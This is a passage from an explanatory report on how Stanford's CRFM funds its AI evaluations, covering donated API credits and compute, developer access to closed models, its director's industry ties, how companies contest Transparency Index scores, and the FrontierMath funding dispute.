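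Open Philanthropy says it left the agenda for the 2017 grant open because it thought Liang might be right where they disagreed, which partly answers the critics. Its grant for HELM also covered fairness, one of the subjects that critics say such donors neglect.

The researchers have a good case too. Zhang and colleagues released their code and data, whereas the British government's AI Safety Institute and OpenAI had used similar competition tasks without making them public. Anyone who thinks Cybench exaggerates the danger can run it and check. In 2024 the agents failed most of the tasks, which is not the result a donor would want if they were looking for alarming findings.

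These replies are more convincing about the findings than about the research agenda. Open Philanthropy's call for proposals influenced research somewhat as an HAI corporate member's money does, since the funder favored certain subjects and the professors decided how to study them. Open Philanthropy is more open than HAI's members, because it publishes what it paid for, and it isn't selling a model. But it still favored one subject, giving almost twelve times as much for the cyber benchmark as for the HELM engineer.

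## Free computing power and model access from the companies CRFM evaluates

CRFM can pay its engineers with philanthropic grants, but it depends on developers to let it test their private models. Several developers have given it free use of their models or computers.

### The donors

Stanford CRFM thanks eight companies on its donor page for donating computing power or access to their models. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha, Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI gave API credits, which are free or prepaid use of a company's models through its programming interface. Google and Together gave computing power, and Microsoft gave both. At least seven of the eight make models that CRFM has tested or graded.

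The page gives no amounts or conditions. Its menu links to HELM but not to the FMTI, so CRFM may have compiled the list before launching the index in October 2023. Some of these companies may have stopped giving since then, and others may have started.

Stanford researchers also get computing time from Google and Microsoft through HAI. In 2021–22, Stanford HAI awarded $2.5 million in Google credits to 59 projects and $330,000 in credits for Microsoft's Azure cloud service to 11. One Azure grant went to Liang to study whether foundation models make results more similar across applications, a possible harm that grows as more people use the same models. HAI didn't publish the size of his grant, but the average for an Azure project was $30,000. Microsoft therefore supported research into a risk of the kind of product it sells, though HAI chose the project.

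Stanford HAI reported $373,050 in cloud credit grants in 2024–25, 87% less than the combined total three years earlier. Changes in how HAI accounts for credits may explain part of the fall. Even so, HAI now seems to be a much smaller source of free computing than it was when CRFM began.

### What HELM costs

CRFM's largest known use of outside models is HELM. For the first edition, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models from 12 organizations. The 17.4 million queries cost $38,001 for commercial APIs and used about 19,500 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time for the open models. The $38,001 is the price of the API use and does not show how much CRFM paid and how much donated credits covered.

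Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that API costs per model ranged from $85 for a small OpenAI model to $10,926 for AI21 Labs' J1-Jumbo. J1-Jumbo accounted for 29% of the API bill, and AI21 Labs is on CRFM's list of credit donors.

These are modest amounts for a research center. The total API bill was about 15% of the $250,000 that Open Philanthropy later gave for a HELM engineer. The computing time equals 116 GPUs running for a week, which a university cluster such as Stanford's Marlowe could probably provide.

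Newer tests are not necessarily cheaper. *MedHELM* (2025), a medical version of HELM, estimates that one update to its leaderboard costs up to $11,739 for nine models, or about $1,300 each. The estimate uses the developers' public prices and includes the cost of having other models grade some answers. Cost is a bigger problem for tests of AI agents because the results vary from run to run, and Hugging Face points out that repeating the tests multiplies the cost.

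CRFM has not disclosed how it pays for HELM's use of closed models in 2025 and 2026. It may still receive credits from the companies on its old list, pay the usual prices with grant money, or do both.

### Models that need the developer's permission

Credits save CRFM money, but access determines which models it can test. Stanford CRFM's *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022) divides the models in the first HELM into open models, which anyone could download; models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which were available through an API; and closed models, which CRFM could test only with the developer's cooperation. The closed models included a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic and TNLG v2, which Microsoft built with the chipmaker Nvidia.

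Those two closed models were among the three most accurate in the study. If their developers had refused access, HELM would have given a misleading picture of the best models of 2022. It was incomplete anyway, because Liang and colleagues did not test PaLM, from Google, or Gopher, from its sister company DeepMind, though they expected both to be quite accurate.

A developer that disliked its results could therefore put pressure on CRFM in several ways:

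- It could stop giving credits. CRFM would then have to find a few thousand dollars for each expensive model, or test it less often.
- It could refuse access to a model that is not on public sale. No amount of grant money would solve this problem.
- It could offer early access to testers it likes. CRFM's leaderboards would then be out of date when a new model gets the most attention.

No developer is publicly known to have done any of this to CRFM. But even an unspoken threat could influence researchers, since they know which companies they will have to ask for help again next year. Companies also have a reason to cooperate, because customers may wonder why a well-known model is missing from a prominent ranking.

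CRFM's main safeguard is publication. Liang and colleagues released every prompt they sent, every answer they received, and the software. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the project's documentation, gives the commands for running the tests and displaying the results. If CRFM secretly raised a donor's score, an outsider could find the discrepancy by grading the same answers again. An outsider with an ordinary paid account could also repeat some of the questions to check that the developer hadn't given CRFM a better version of the model than its customers get.

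This protects published scores well. It does much less for tests that CRFM never ran and models it never got to use, because there are no answers to check. Once a company retires a closed model, outsiders can regrade its old answers but can't ask it anything new.

The first HELM results contain some evidence that CRFM did not spare donors from criticism. Microsoft gave the center credits and computing power, and its model TNLG v2 came second on accuracy. But the researchers also reported what they called a precipitous drop in the model's accuracy on one reading test, from 72.6% to 38.9%, when they made small changes to the text, such as typing errors.

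### Liang's ties to Together AI and Microsoft

Liang has personal links to two of the in-kind donors. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, he has been a co-founder of Together AI since July 2022 and was a consultant at Microsoft from May 2018 to May 2023. He held both roles when HELM was released in November 2022.

Together sells computing power and access to open models. CRFM thanks the company for computing power on its donor page but doesn't mention that Liang, the center's director, co-founded it. The gift presumably cost Together money, so it did not directly enrich Liang. A conflict of interest would be more serious if CRFM bought services from Together or ranked it against other companies that run models for customers.

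The FMTI doesn't grade Together, but Together benefits when more good models are open, and the 2025 index gives developers a point for releasing their models' weights. Developers that do so also score higher overall on average. Together's interest in open models is a weak reason to distrust the index, because one point in 100 is too little to make a company release a model, and researchers who have no stake in Together also value openness. It is still a reason for Liang to disclose his connection to Together wherever CRFM compares open and closed models.

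*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) and the 2025 edition both include a conflict-of-interest statement that uses a deliberately broad definition of a conflict. The 2025 statement lists each researcher's ties separately, including Liang's postdoctoral year at Google, which ended in 2012, and Sayash Kapoor's job at Meta, which ended in 2020.

The most recent conflict arose during the project, when Kevin Klyman, one of the index's main authors, started a job at Google in October 2025. The researchers wrote that they had settled all the scores before then, that Klyman took no further part, and that Rishi Bommasani reviewed his contributions. Bommasani leads the index, so this review was internal. Google's score was close to the average.

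### How companies can contest their scores

The FMTI depends less on donated access than HELM does, because its researchers mostly grade what companies disclose. But they work closely with those companies. Before publishing the 2023 edition, they let the ten developers contest their scores. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that all ten replied and eight objected to some of the scores.

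The 2025 process gave companies more chances to respond:

1. Seven of the 13 companies submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers wrote reports for the other six from public sources.
2. Two researchers scored each company separately on all 100 questions. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the other cases by discussion.
3. Each company got its provisional scores and had a week to reply. Many then exchanged emails or held meetings with the researchers.
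4. The researchers sent the companies their final reports before publication, and the release materials a few days ahead.

Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points at the third step, after companies had seen their provisional grades. That was nearly a quarter of the final average of 40.7. AI21 Labs, which donated credits, gained the most, with 19 points.

A company that publishes a missing fact has become more transparent and should get the point, so the exchange need not be bargaining. Non-donors had the same chance to reply. But the arrangement favors companies with staff to spare, and the researchers acknowledge that scores depend heavily on the effort companies make.

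For the six companies that sent no report, the researchers also used an AI agent to search for information. They built it on Claude 4, a model from Anthropic, which was one of the six. The agent found relevant information that people had missed on an average of 13 questions per company. The researchers reviewed everything it found, which limits the risk of bias toward Anthropic.

IBM, which pays HAI as a corporate member, scored 95 points in 2025, the highest score in the index's history and 31 points more than it got in 2024. It earned every available point for disclosing how it built its model, including an estimated cost of $10 million. Membership does not explain IBM's result, because anyone can look up those disclosures and Google, also a member, scored 54 points lower.

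### Whether donors scored better

The simplest way to look for favoritism is to compare donors' scores with other companies' scores. The 2023 index is the best edition for this because it is probably the closest in date to CRFM's donor list.

| Developer | Score in 2023 | Gift on CRFM's list | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | none | public |
| Hugging Face | 53 | none | public |
| OpenAI | 48 | API credits | private |
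| Stability AI | 47 | none | public |
| Google | 40 | computing power | private |
| Anthropic | 36 | API credits | private |
| Cohere | 34 | API credits | private |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | API credits | private |
| Inflection | 21 | none | private |
| Amazon | 12 | none | private |

The four companies that gave API credits averaged 35.8 points, slightly below the other six, which averaged 37.8. If Google counts as a donor because it gave computing power, donors averaged 36.6 and the others 37.4.

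This is weak evidence that CRFM was fair. Scores varied so much that the two averages would have to differ by more than 20 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Leaving out just one company, Amazon, also raises the average for companies that gave no credits from 37.8 to 43.

The groups also differ in how open their models are. Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI published their models' weights, so outsiders need no credits to run them, and developers that publish weights tend to score high. Among the seven developers that kept their weights private, the credit donors averaged 35.8 and the others 24.3. Critics could cite that gap of more than 11 points as evidence of bias, although CRFM's defenders could cite the comparison of all ten developers.

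Neither would have proved anything. Companies that are generous to researchers may simply be more open in general, and the 2023 index gave companies a point for having a clear process for giving outsiders access. A small favor to one company would also not show up in an average. A better test would be to give the published evidence to scorers with no link to CRFM and see whether they award the same points. CRFM has made this possible by publishing its scores and the reasons for them.

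Repeating the comparison for 2025 would require a donor list from about that year, but the only known CRFM list is either too old or too uncertainly dated to use.

### The FrontierMath dispute

A dispute over another benchmark shows why the timing and terms of support matter. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it did not know OpenAI was paying.

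OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train models on them. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and said it would be able to check OpenAI's results with a separate set of problems that the company had not seen. When outsiders first saw the score, they had no way to confirm that OpenAI had kept its promise.

CRFM is in a better position than Epoch because it names its donors on a public page and released HELM's prompts to everyone, so no donor got private access to them. But any developer can train on a published test, deliberately or by accident, and Liang and colleagues warned that they had only a limited understanding of how much this had affected their results. CRFM's donor list also leaves out when each company gave its support and on what conditions, which are the details that caused the trouble at Epoch.

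### The case for and against accepting credits

Researchers who accept credits can test more models, more often, and spend their grants on people. Credits are also common in the field. For example, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), a study of how to test AI models, thanks OpenAI for research access and Microsoft for a grant. Banning such help would hurt small university groups most, while the companies would keep publishing tests of their own models.

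Refusing credits also wouldn't end the more important dependence, which is on the companies for access to their models. A tester who pays full price for a closed model still needs the company to keep selling it and has to accept its terms of use.

CRFM could turn down free credits, since HELM's API costs have been low enough for a well-funded center to afford. If it can replace a gift worth a few thousand dollars, it gains little by accepting one that makes readers wonder what the donor expected. Buying access like any other customer would also make it harder for a developer to single out the center's account. This argument is convincing for models on public sale, as long as tests remain cheap. It fails for models that a company shares only with chosen testers, and paying would become less practical if CRFM ran many more tests of agents.

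Rules for companies could make testers more independent, whether or not the testers take credits. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* includes three questions that such rules could build on, though it doesn't impose any rules itself. They cover whether a developer discloses how outsiders can get API credits, whether it gives anyone special access, and what its policy is on legal action against people who test its models in good faith. A company that awarded credits by a published procedure would find it harder to reward friendly researchers and cut off critical ones.

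Companies have been slow to adopt even the first of these practices. Only Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer got the point for credits in 2025. OpenAI did not, although it had given credits to CRFM.
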